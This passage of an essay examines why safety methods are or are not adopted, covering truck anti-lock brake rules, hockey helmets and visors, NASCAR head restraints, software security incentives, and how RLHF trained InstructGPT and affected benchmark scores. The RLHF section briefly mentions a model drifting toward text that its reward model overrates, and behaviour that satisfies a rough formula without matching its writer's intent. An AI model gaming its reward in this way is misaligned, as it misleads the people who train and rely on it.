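The judges particularly criticized how little NHTSA had tested. Before the standard took effect, the agency had not tested the reliability of trucks with the new parts, apart from one earlier study that did not include stops at higher speeds. By July 1976, more than a year after the effective date, it had not tested whether trucks on sale complied. It had relied on some manufacturers' assurances, the absence of reported accidents and a trial of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. This evidence could easily miss the faults, because they appeared with use.

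The court struck down the required stopping distances from 60 mph, which removed the practical need for ABS. It found a strong probability that a substantial number of the new trucks had made the roads more dangerous, but it did not find that ABS had done so overall. Before NHTSA could require ABS again, it would need convincing data on the reliability and safety of trucks in actual use.

### What had changed by 1995

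In 1991, Congress told the Department of Transportation to start work on new rules for truck brakes and to consider ABS. When NHTSA issued the resulting rule in March 1995, it gave five reasons why the court's objections no longer applied:

- ABS technology had advanced dramatically, and trucks around the world used it every day.
- NHTSA's study of working fleets had found ABS reliable.
- In road tests, tractors with ABS were much more stable than tractors without it.
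- The new rule did not require the very strong brakes of 1975, so a truck whose ABS failed would brake like an ordinary truck.
- Manufacturers could meet the new test requirements in practice.

NHTSA's fleet study, which ran from 1988 to 1993, provided the kind of evidence the court had asked for. It followed 200 tractors and 50 trailers with ABS, and 88 tractors and 35 trailers without it. The tractors with ABS covered almost 40 million miles in their two-year test. ABS raised the cost of maintaining a tractor by less than 1%. Servicing the ABS cost about 0.05 cents a mile, compared with at least $1.38 a mile to run a truck with a driver.

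About 63% of the tractors still needed some work on their ABS during the two years, not counting repairs to faults in the original installation. Most of this work was inspections and adjustments, many of them prompted by false warnings. Only one of the 421 recorded incidents reduced a tractor's braking, and the driver stopped safely.

NHTSA also compared the results with experience in Europe, where operators had reported one or two failed ABS components per 1,000 vehicles a month. NHTSA says it had therefore expected between 4 and 20 failures among the 200 tractors, and 19 occurred. But the European rates imply only about 5 to 10 failures for 200 tractors over two years, so the American trial had roughly two to four times as many, though 19 failures in 40 million miles is still very few.

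A final survey found that ABS worked on 97% of the test tractors in the fleets that kept maintaining it. In three fleets that had stopped maintaining it, ABS no longer worked on two-thirds of the tractors. That is about as bad as Consolidated Freightways' result in 1975, which suggests that neglect could have caused some of the earlier failures too. It can't have caused all of them, because many 1970s devices failed on delivery or soon afterwards.

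Engineers had fixed other faults by redesigning the electronics. They used shielded wiring and better signal processing to deal with radio interference, and NHTSA knew of no such failures in the newer systems. ABS also improved the truck's ordinary performance. In tests on dry concrete from 60 mph, it shortened stops by as much as 47% for a tractor without a trailer and 29% for one with an empty trailer, but by only 4% for a fully loaded truck.

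NHTSA's fourth reason fits less well with the idea that engineers removed the cost. ABS failures were so dangerous in the 1970s partly because Standard 121 also led manufacturers to install stronger brakes. Regulators removed that danger by relaxing the braking requirements, which they could have done in 1975 without any improvement in ABS.

NHTSA phased in the new requirement, starting with tractors in March 1997, followed by air-braked trailers, buses and single-unit trucks in March 1998, and trucks and buses with hydraulic brakes in March 1999. Vehicle and brake manufacturers, several of which had fought the first rule, generally supported the new one, but many of their customers did not. The American Trucking Associations wanted to delay the rule for tractors until the end of 1999, and several other trade groups opposed it because of the cost.

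The delivery company UPS reported that the ABS warning light was on in 40% of a sample of new vehicles it had received since 1990. NHTSA replied that UPS had not given the causes and that simple adjustments might have been enough to fix the problem. The faults may well have been a nuisance for UPS, but a faulty ABS now normally left the driver with ordinary brakes.

### Did the new ABS prevent crashes?

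Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, evaluated the rule for NHTSA using police reports from seven states and a national record of fatal crashes. Allen assumed that tractors from model year 1998 or later had ABS and those from 1996 or earlier did not, and excluded model year 1997 because the rule took effect partway through it.

The newer tractors might have differed in how far or where they travelled, which could also affect how many crashes they had. To allow for this, Allen compared crashes that ABS might prevent, such as jackknifing, with a control group of crashes it should not affect, such as those in which another vehicle hit the truck from behind. If older tractors had 100 crashes of the preventable type for every 100 in the control group, and newer tractors had 94, Allen would attribute a 6% reduction to ABS.

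The first estimate was a 13% reduction in the crashes that ABS might prevent. But the tractors without ABS were older when they crashed, and adjusting for age cut the estimate to 6%, which was still statistically significant. Crashes that ABS might prevent made up about half the total, so ABS prevented about 3% of all crashes. For fatal crashes, the estimated reduction was 4% of those that ABS might prevent, or 2% of the total, but this could be due to chance.

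The benefit was much larger for the crashes that ABS is best suited to prevent. In Florida, tractors with ABS had 65% to 76% fewer jackknifes relative to the control group, depending on whether the trailer also had ABS. But collisions with animals, pedestrians and cyclists increased, as did fatal crashes in which the truck rear-ended another vehicle, and these increases partly offset the gains.

Allen's overall estimate of 3% was well below what NHTSA had expected. Its 1995 economic assessment had used a German study in which engineers judged, crash by crash, that ABS would have prevented almost 9% of crashes involving tractor-trailers. Allen's estimate may be too low, because some of the older tractors already had ABS and some of the newer ones had ABS that no longer worked. Still, the improved ABS was reliable long before anyone could show that it saved many lives.

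### Would fleets have bought ABS once it worked?

If faults were the main thing keeping ABS off trucks, buyers should have wanted it once engineers had fixed them. Europe provides a test, because manufacturers there kept improving ABS after the American failure. European fleets that NHTSA studied in 1987 reported few failures, no radio interference and drivers who liked the system, but only about 4.5% of trucks and tractors in Western Europe had ABS. The share of new trucks with ABS may have been higher, since trucks stay in service for years, but 4.5% is still low for a device that worked. European countries then made ABS compulsory for new models of the heaviest trucks from October 1991.

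American buyers behaved similarly. A-C Sparkplug was making about 180,000 ABS units a year before the 1978 ruling, but only about 500 by 1984. Kelley recalls in *Easy ABS brakes hit US* that when new systems began to appear in the 1980s, many buyers chose to leave them off.

Six of the seven major American truck manufacturers had announced ABS as standard equipment on at least some models before NHTSA issued the 1995 rule. These announcements are not clear evidence of voluntary adoption, because NHTSA had proposed the requirement in September 1993 and the manufacturers knew it was probably coming. Better engineering made the second requirement workable and won over the manufacturers, but there is little sign that it would have put ABS on most trucks without a requirement.

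### How long the distrust lasted

The first rule probably made truckers more suspicious of the second. Truck News' *ABS* (2002) blamed the "debacle" of the mid-1970s for the slow and reluctant response when ABS returned. That judgment is plausible and came from people who knew the industry, but the low uptake in Europe suggests that many American fleets would have turned ABS down even without memories of the 1970s.

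The failure also delayed ABS more directly. NHTSA could not require it again without the data the court had demanded, and the main fleet study did not begin until 1988. The ruling also led to better evidence. NHTSA later said in a letter that it had begun its research on the stability of heavy vehicles in response to the case.

Distrust of ABS itself seems to have faded once truckers had used the new version. The same Truck News article said that living with ABS had generally been easier than people once feared. Resentment of how the government had introduced it lasted longer. Transport Topics' *Shades of the ABS Fiasco* used the story to attack new rules for diesel engines and blamed the ABS requirement for a collapse in truck sales, though the recession of the mid-1970s is an obvious alternative cause. Condra (2006), in *Revising Stopping Distances*, still contrasted modern regulators with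 those "who forced the brake law on us". Land Line cited the failures of 1975 as a reason to hesitate over requiring automatic emergency braking, a different technology.

In October 2010, William Trescott of Texas petitioned NHTSA to drop the ABS requirement. As alternatives, he proposed giving drivers an off switch or having ABS turn itself off above 55 mph. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011) describes the petition and gives the agency's reasons for denying it.

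The petition's arguments were new, so it is poor evidence that the old belief had survived. Trescott accepted that ABS prevents jackknifing and relied on Allen's figures, including a 30% increase in fatal rear-end crashes on rural interstate highways. Trescott argued that carriers used to fire bad drivers after a jackknife, but that with ABS those drivers kept their jobs and had other kinds of crashes.

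NHTSA replied that neither it nor Trescott had data to support the claim about drivers. It also objected that the 30% figure came from an early stage of Allen's analysis. After Allen adjusted for road type and lighting, the increase in fatal rear-end crashes across all roads was 10% and no longer statistically significant. In the state data, which included less serious crashes, the median result was a 1% decrease. This is a good answer to the demand to scrap ABS, but NHTSA admitted it could not explain the increase in fatal rear-end crashes.

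By then, NHTSA also had a new reason to keep ABS. In 2009 it had cut the permitted stopping distances for new tractors by 30%, starting with most of those built from August 2011. A tractor without a trailer now had to stop from 60 mph in 235 feet instead of 335. Manufacturers could meet the new limits with stronger brakes because ABS would keep the wheels from locking. Much the same combination had failed in 1975, but this time NHTSA had waited until ABS was reliable before asking for stronger brakes. The new limits also weakened one of the agency's assurances from 1995, since a new tractor whose ABS fails is once again left with stronger brakes than earlier tractors had.

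## The view that incentives mattered more than beliefs: helmets in ice hockey and head restraints in racing

Many truck fleets turned down anti-lock brakes even after engineers had made them reliable. This is unsurprising if incentives mattered more than beliefs, because people can judge a safety method correctly and still have good reason to refuse it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument of this kind, about ice hockey players who would not wear helmets.

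### Why a player might refuse a helmet

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, who suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick in 1969. Newsweek reported afterwards that players avoided helmets out of vanity, from fear of ridicule, and because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it because the others did. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another player, Don Awrey, said he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he didn't.

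Schelling gives no numbers for hockey, but invented ones can illustrate his argument. Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 3 to the player who wears it, but wearing it puts him at a competitive disadvantage worth 4, perhaps because he sees a little less than his opponents. His opponents gain what he loses, so each player also gains 4 times the share of the other players who wear helmets.

A player in a helmet then gets 3 − 4 = −1 plus that gain, while a bareheaded player gets 0 plus the same gain, so going bareheaded is better by 1 whatever the others do. If everyone goes bareheaded for this reason, each player gets 0. If everyone wore a helmet, nobody would have an edge and each player would get 3 − 4 + 4 = 3.

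Schelling calls this a multiperson prisoner's dilemma. Everyone has the same best choice regardless of what the others do, yet everyone is better off the more the others choose the opposite. Schelling also asks how many people must cooperate before they gain by it, even if nobody else joins. With these numbers, a group of 21 players needs seven. Each of the seven sees six of the other 20 in helmets and gets −1 + 4 × 6/20 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 he would get if nobody wore one. But the 14 bareheaded players get 1.4 each, and any of the seven could get 1.2 by taking his helmet off, so an agreement among the seven to wear helmets will not last unless someone enforces it.

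Now suppose the helmet has no effect on play. The 4 disappears from both places, so a player gets 3 with a helmet and 0 without one, and each player should wear one even if nobody else does. But if the players wrongly believe the 4 still applies, they will play without helmets and support a helmet rule, for the same reasons as in the real dilemma. An outsider sees the same behavior and hears the same complaints in both cases.

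Ridicule is a better explanation than the dilemma for the player who went bareheaded "because the other guys don't." In the dilemma, he would leave his helmet off even if everyone else wore one. Suppose instead that helmets have no effect on play, but a player who wears one suffers ridicule worth 4 times the share of the others who are bareheaded. If nobody else wears a helmet, he gets 3 − 4 = −1 by wearing one, where the 3 is the value of the protection. Once more than a quarter of the others wear helmets, he does better with one than without.

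| Why players go bareheaded | If no other player wears a helmet | If every other player wears one |
|---|---|---|
| A real competitive cost | Helmet −1, bare 0 | Helmet 3, bare 4 |
| A cost that players only imagine (true values) | Helmet 3, bare 0 | Helmet 3, bare 0 |
| Ridicule | Helmet −1, bare 0 | Helmet 3, bare 0 |

The reasons for playing without a helmet also have different remedies. If players only imagine that helmets hurt performance, a good measurement would correct the belief. If they fear ridicule, a push can get enough of them into helmets for the habit to sustain itself. Schelling distinguishes such self-sustaining outcomes from those that need continued enforcement. A rule can also remove the stigma directly. Schelling remarks that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that his league requires. A rule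 has to stay in force only when helmets put players at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Helmets in the NHL

In August 1979 the National Hockey League (NHL), the top professional league, required helmets for every player who had signed his first professional contract after June 1 of that year. Players who had signed earlier could sign a waiver and go without. In the 1978–79 season, 70% of players already wore helmets, according to a joint statement by the league and the players' union quoted in Hockey Blog In Canada's *Waiving Off Safety* (2020).

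That figure contradicts part of a popular version of Schelling's story. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times said that hockey players left to themselves "invariably skate without helmets" but almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. The first claim was untrue by 1979. The second does not come from Schelling's 1973 paper, which mentions no ballots and relies on the one anonymous player in Newsweek.

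The 70% is consistent with a dilemma if players valued protection differently. A player who valued it at 5 would wear a helmet despite a competitive disadvantage of 4, while a teammate who valued it at 3 would not. The exempt players' later behavior is harder to explain this way. As helmeted newcomers filled the league, the older players kept whatever edge a bare head had given them, so in a true dilemma they had no new reason to start wearing helmets, but most of them did. Hockey Blog In Canada found that the great majority of those who had signed waivers wore a helmet at some point in their careers. By 1989, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet holdouts*, a bareheaded player was an unusual sight, though this was partly because some had retired. The list of waivers also overstates how many players meant to go bareheaded, since it includes Wayne Gretzky, who always wore a helmet.

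Ridicule, which fades as helmets become common, explains the change better, and so does improved equipment. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* says that improvements in ventilation, comfort and visibility during the 1970s made helmets more acceptable to professionals, which would mean that the change came partly from engineers removing a real drawback.

Some players did believe that helmets made them worse. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, quotes Doug Wilson of Chicago, who had worn one after a couple of concussions and stopped as soon as he could because he thought he played better without it. Wilson had tried both, but a player recovering from concussions can't easily tell how his helmet affects his play. His teammate Bob Murray thought that, apart from discomfort, about the only drawback was that fans couldn't recognize the players as easily.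 Don Cherry, who coached the Colorado Rockies, similarly complained about lost identity. Avoiding these drawbacks would not give a bareheaded player an edge over his opponents.

### Visors, and what they do to a player's game

The argument began again over visors, the clear shields that hang from a helmet and protect the eyes. In 1998–99, 15% of NHL players wore one. The Hockey News' *Visor usage in NHL levels off* reports that the share then rose every year until it reached 59% in 2009, and was still 59% of 647 players a year later.

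Most of these players came from leagues that required visors, so those who went without had generally worn one for years and taken it off on reaching the NHL. Unlike most C programmers judging bounds checks, they were choosing from experience. Bruno Gervais, then of the New York Islanders, removed his after five years in the NHL and felt that the comfort gave him an advantage. Others attributed the choice to appearances. ISHN's *Hockey players shun eye protection* repeats a remark by the former Montreal forward Guy Carbonneau that "guys think you aren't tough if you wear one."

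Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, used differences in league rules to test whether visors made players worse. Simply comparing players with and without visors would have made visors look helpful, because those who chose them were better scorers to begin with. Of 833 players active in the NHL between 2001 and 2006, 268 wore a visor by choice and 565 did not. The European, minor and junior leagues in the study required everyone to wear one. When players moved between the NHL and one of those leagues, therefore, only the 565 started or stopped wearing a visor. If visors hurt performance, the 565 should have done worse, relative to the 268, in the leagues that required them.

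After adjusting for the player, the league and the season, Chong and Restrepo estimated that wearing a visor slightly reduced a player's scoring, by 0.025 goals a game (the average was 0.24) and 0.044 points a game (the average was 0.62). Players get a point for each goal and each assist. Over an 82-game season, the reduction is about two goals and three or four points. They call the effects small and not very robust, and they found no statistically significant reduction among players who went to other leagues when the 2004–05 NHL season was cancelled.

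The averages in the paper's summary table differ slightly in the opposite direction. The 565 players scored about 0.41 more points a game in leagues that required visors than in the NHL, while the 268 scored 0.36 more, so the loss appears only after the adjustments. The true loss could be zero, but it could also be a couple of goals a season, which a player at risk of losing his place might reasonably care about.

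The same study found a clearer effect on fouls. In hockey a player who commits a foul usually has to leave the ice for a few minutes, and requiring a player to wear a visor added 0.19 penalty minutes a game to an average of 1.14. Chong and Restrepo interpret this as risk compensation, meaning that players took more risks because they felt better protected. Bryan Berard, who lost most of the sight in one eye in 2000, had predicted this, and Cherry had warned in 1979 that helmets would lead to more fouls with the stick. Schelling's argument assumes that a player's opponents are better off when he puts on protection. If he also hits them more often, they gain less than in the invented numbers, and the case for a rule is weaker.

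Going without a visor was dangerous. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Research shows visor usage leads to four-fold reduction in injuries* describes a study of ten seasons up to 2013, led by Jonathan Micieli. Players without visors had 4.23 times the risk of an eye injury compared with players who wore them. They also fought more and played more aggressively, so the visor may not account for all of the difference.

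BMJ's *Should the NHL Mandate Visors?* (2013) explains that in March 2013 the league wanted a visor rule, but the players' union stood in the way because it thought players should have the choice. Berard agreed with the union, despite his injury and although he credited his visor with saving him from many later ones. Players caught in a dilemma over visors should have wanted a rule, so the union's stance counts against the claim that everyone privately wanted one. It doesn't rule out a dilemma, since a player who gains from going without a visor would rather keep that freedom if most of his opponents wear one anyway.

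The league's own financial losses from eye injuries don't explain its support very well. Micieli's team put the cost of missed games at more than $32 million over ten seasons, or little more than $100,000 per season for each of the 30 clubs.

The players' union agreed to a rule requiring visors in June 2013, three months after a puck badly injured the eye of Marc Staal, a New York Rangers defenseman who was not wearing one. The rule covered only players with fewer than 25 games of NHL experience, so nearly all of the union's existing members could still choose whether to wear a visor. By March 2025, five players remained without visors (Altoona Mirror, 2025).

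### The HANS device

When a racing car hits a wall, the belts hold the driver's body but his head keeps moving forward, and the strain on the neck can fracture the base of the skull. The Head and Neck Support (HANS) device is a stiff collar that sits under the shoulder belts and is strapped to the helmet to hold the head back. Racing driver Jim Downing and his brother-in-law Robert Hubbard developed it in 1986 and began selling it to racers in 1991, according to Sports Illustrated's *Mandated 10 years ago, HANS device has ushered in era of safety* (2011).

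Ten years later few drivers had one. HowStuffWorks reports that Hubbard and Downing's company was making only three or four a day in the weeks before the Daytona 500 of February 2001, the first race of the season in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. Drivers complained that the device was bulky, restricted their movement and would make it harder to get out of a car in an emergency. One of them, the seven-time champion Dale Earnhardt, died of a skull fracture in that race, and the company received nearly three dozen orders within hours.

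After the crash, Mark Martin said he could tell just by looking at the HANS device that he would never wear it, a belief he had not tested. Deseret News' *NASCAR drivers still leery of HANS*, which quotes him, also reports that NASCAR's president, Mike Helton, refused to require the device while so many questions about it remained open. Money was not the obstacle, because Ford had offered to buy one for any driver who wanted it.

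On October 17, 2001, NASCAR ordered drivers in its top three series to wear either a HANS or a rival restraint, the Hutchens device. News On 6 (2001) reports that 42 of the 43 drivers in the top series already wore one regularly. Only Tony Stewart consistently refused. The order did make use more consistent, because nine drivers had raced without a restraint two days earlier at Martinsville, a short track where speeds are lower.

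Little of this looks like Schelling's dilemma. A restraint that limits head movement might slow a driver down, but the drivers complained mainly about comfort and their own safety. A driver who fears that he won't get out of a burning car fears it whether or not his rivals wear the device. Forty-two of 43 drivers put on a restraint before they had to, which they would not have done if each had been better off without one.

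The sequence of events fits a mixture of the other explanations. NASCAR widened the driver's window so that a driver wearing a HANS could climb out more easily, which suggests that the fear of being trapped had some basis and that engineers reduced it. NASCAR also ran seminars for drivers. Jeff Gordon, who was then leading the championship, said it had taken him time to get comfortable with the device and understand how it worked. The run of deaths also made the danger hard to dismiss. Adam Petty and Kenny Irwin had died of the same kind of injury before Earnhardt, but their deaths had not persuaded most drivers to wear one. Blaise Alexander died of it in a lesser series two weeks before the order.

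NASCAR's vice president, George Pyne, said the organization had waited to require head restraints until drivers were comfortable with them, because a device that made drivers feel less safe would endanger everyone on the track. The Record-Courier's *NASCAR requires head restraints* attributed the decision to pressure from the press and fans instead. Both accounts could be true, though pressure can't explain when drivers chose to wear the restraints themselves, since most of those choices came before the requirement. Formula 1 had backed away from requiring restraints that same season.

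According to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, nobody died in its top three series in the 20 years after Dale Earnhardt's death. NASCAR also made major changes to its tracks and cars in that period, so the absence of deaths can't be attributed to head restraints alone.

### When someone else suffers the loss

A hockey player or racing driver who refuses protection risks his own eyes or neck, but in software, the company that could prevent a break-in often loses little when one happens. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, centers on this problem and argues that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does.

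Anderson's best example is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money on measures that worked. The comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks differed in other ways too. But it is hard to blame the carelessness on a fear of cost, because the careless banks spent more on security.

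Software companies have a further reason to neglect security. Customers tend to choose the system that most other people use, so a company that releases its product early can capture a market and keep it. Anderson argued that companies therefore profit by shipping first and fixing security later, when customers can no longer easily leave.

Schelling's and Anderson's arguments affect opposite sides of the rule for adoption. In Schelling's dilemma, the hockey player bears the whole loss from an injury, but wearing a helmet puts him at a competitive disadvantage of 4. The players as a group lose nothing from helmets, since their competitive losses and gains cancel out. For Anderson's software company, security may cost the same whoever pays for it, but most of the loss from a break-in falls on customers. Requiring every player to wear a helmet solves the hockey player's problem by removing his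 rivals' advantage. The software company will change its behavior if the law makes it pay for break-ins, even if its competitors do nothing.

### Adoption before any rule

The main problem for the incentive view is that much of the adoption was voluntary. Helmet use reached 70% before the NHL required helmets, visor use rose from 15% to 59%, and almost every driver in NASCAR's top series chose to wear a head restraint. Google added bounds checks to its own servers, though no law required it, after trials showed that the checks slowed its programs very little.

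In all four cases, though, the adopters themselves would have suffered much of the harm from going without the method. Google's own services, for example, crashed when its programs read past the end of an array. Even on the incentive view, learning a method's true effect on performance should change behavior in such cases. It should matter much less where the harm falls on others, and trucks fit that prediction fairly well. A jackknifing truck endangers everyone on the road, and few European fleets bought ABS before governments required it, even though it worked.

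Of the four methods, only bounds checks spread because someone had measured how much they reduced performance. Drivers accepted head restraints because of fear after a death, a wider window and months of practice, and hockey players probably accepted helmets because of better designs and changing fashion. Visors could have been a good test of whether measurement persuades players. A careful estimate of their effect on scoring might have convinced some of the 41% who still went without in 2010, but Chong and Restrepo published theirs four years after the league had made visors compulsory for new players.

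## The view that only safety methods that pay are adopted: training language models on human feedback

Hockey players, racing drivers and truck fleets all gave some weight to protection, even when they decided against it. A more cynical view is that firms give protection almost no weight and adopt only the safety methods that also improve the product.

People who hold this view usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Researchers who wanted AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have developed the modern form of the method in 2017. By 2023 the leading developers were using it to turn language models into chatbots, and customers much preferred the result.

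### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. This teaches it to continue a text, which isn't the same as doing what the text asks. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the requested story.

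As a first step, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples, a standard method called *supervised* training.

The contractors then compared answers. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If one answer scores d points more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer it with probability

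p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%, and a lead of 0 means 50%. The error for each pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the contractor chose. The error is 0.13 when p is 88% and 2.1 when p is 12%. Training adjusts the scores to make the average error over all the pairs as small as possible.

In the last step, InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read these answers. The algorithm tried to maximize

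average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of [ log π(z) ]

- x is a prompt and y is the answer that the model writes.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, which has only imitated examples, would give it.
- z is a piece of ordinary pretraining text, and π(z) is the probability that the model in training assigns to it.
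- β and γ set how much the second and third terms count.

The β term penalizes drift from the starting model. Suppose an answer scores 2, and training has made the model 1,000 times as likely to give it. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so with β at 0.02, OpenAI's usual setting, the penalty is 0.14 and the answer counts as 1.86. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI tried removing the penalty and making it 100 times as large, and raters disliked the answers in both cases. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it to repair damage that showed up in tests.

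### From Atari games to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as cleaning a table. A rough formula often produces behavior that satisfies the formula but isn't what its writer wanted. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing systems by having people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

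The method was designed to reduce the cost of people's time. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to score all of it would be "prohibitively expensive". A reward model did most of the scoring, so people had to judge less than 1% of the practice.

Applying human feedback training to language models took longer than planned. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that a mid-2017 trial with an older type of language model did not look promising enough to expand. Christiano had hoped to have the method working on language models by the first half of 2018, but OpenAI finished the first such project in 2019, after building a good deal of infrastructure for it.

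In that project, Ziegler and others trained models to continue text in a particular style and to summarize it. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to this work and to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and others on summarization. Christiano thought the summarization work looked ready for production, and part of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. The InstructGPT paper appeared in March 2022 and ChatGPT that November. Two months later, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Meta used RLHF for the chat versions of Llama 2, released in July 2023.

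OpenAI's customers seem to have received models trained on human feedback before any trained with reinforcement learning. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, citing OpenAI's list of its models, wrote that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating answers that raters scored highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning and came out days before ChatGPT. The distinction matters because developers worried about alignment in general and, separately, about reinforcement learning.

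### Weaker models and unstable training

People worried that alignment would make models less capable. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called this "a general concern", and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) said people often asked whether it was true. Ouyang and colleagues warned that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

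All three statements come from teams that were building such methods and hoped to show that the loss in performance was small. None of the statements mentions a developer who rejected a method because of this loss. They show that people discussed the worry, but they are weak evidence that it kept anyone from adopting a method.

The evidence for the worry about reinforcement learning is better, because some of the doubters described it themselves. According to *Llama 2* (2023), many researchers on Meta's project at first preferred to train on answers written by people, which offered a "denser signal". Every word of a written answer shows the model what to do, while reinforcement learning gives it a single score for the whole answer. Reinforcement learning was also known for being unstable and seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to people who worked on language.

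"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports that many of the model's developers preferred supervised annotation until they tried reinforcement learning, which proved "highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness." The paper explains that writers vary a lot, so a model that imitates them also learns from their worst answers, and it can't write better than the best of them. Raters probably agree with one another more when they compare two answers, and they can recognize an answer that is better than any they could have written.

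The reputation for instability had some basis. Bai and colleagues ran into stability problems in 2022 and expected to do better with experience. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model as large as GPT-3 could be unstable, so they used a much smaller one. Some of their reinforcement learning runs also broke down when each adjustment to the model was too large. Engineers handled these problems with careful tuning, which takes time and skill that a team new to the field may lack.

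The fear that training on human feedback would take too much computing had less basis, at least by 2022. Training the largest InstructGPT took 1.6% as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. Imitating examples alone took 0.13%, so a team could reasonably say that reinforcement learning needed far more computing, but both took little compared with pretraining. These figures cover a single training run and leave out failed experiments and the contractors' pay, so they are lower than Leike's estimate of the full development tax.

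### What happened to the models' abilities

Askell and colleagues tested a much milder method than RLHF. Before each task, they showed the model 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers a model learns. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the conversations than without them, and the two largest did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues cautioned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

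OpenAI's results for InstructGPT depended heavily on what it measured. On prompts like those customers sent, raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Many of the test prompts came from users of early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar for prompts written for GPT-3.

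A company selling access to a language model could offer answers that people liked better from a model less than a hundredth of the size and far cheaper to run.

On standard academic tests, however, the same training made the model worse. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After imitating examples | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
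|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, using the γ term. This recovered more than the whole loss on HellaSwag, over three-quarters of it on SQuADv2 and about two-thirds on translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting, even to 100 times its usual level, did not restore the scores, and the answers earned much less reward. Mixing in the text doubled the time that the reinforcement learning took, so the recovery required more computing.

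Performance on DROP hardly recovered, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "minimal performance regressions". But much of the loss may come from the form of the answers. The test measures how closely an answer matches a short expected one, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the final InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, a gap of 2 points, compared with 12 without them.

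Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models of the same seven sizes as Askell and colleagues and averaged their scores over seven tests. The small models scored much worse after RLHF, a loss that Bai and colleagues call a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it contained some. RLHF also made models already trained on code better at programming. Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training harms the abilities of large models.

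Size alone does not remove the loss. OpenAI's largest model had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's and still lost ability before OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' results. Anthropic mostly used multiple-choice questions and short completions, while OpenAI's worst losses came in translation and in questions about a passage, which were not among Anthropic's seven tests. Anthropic had also collected its feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and that feedback may have suited large models better than small ones.

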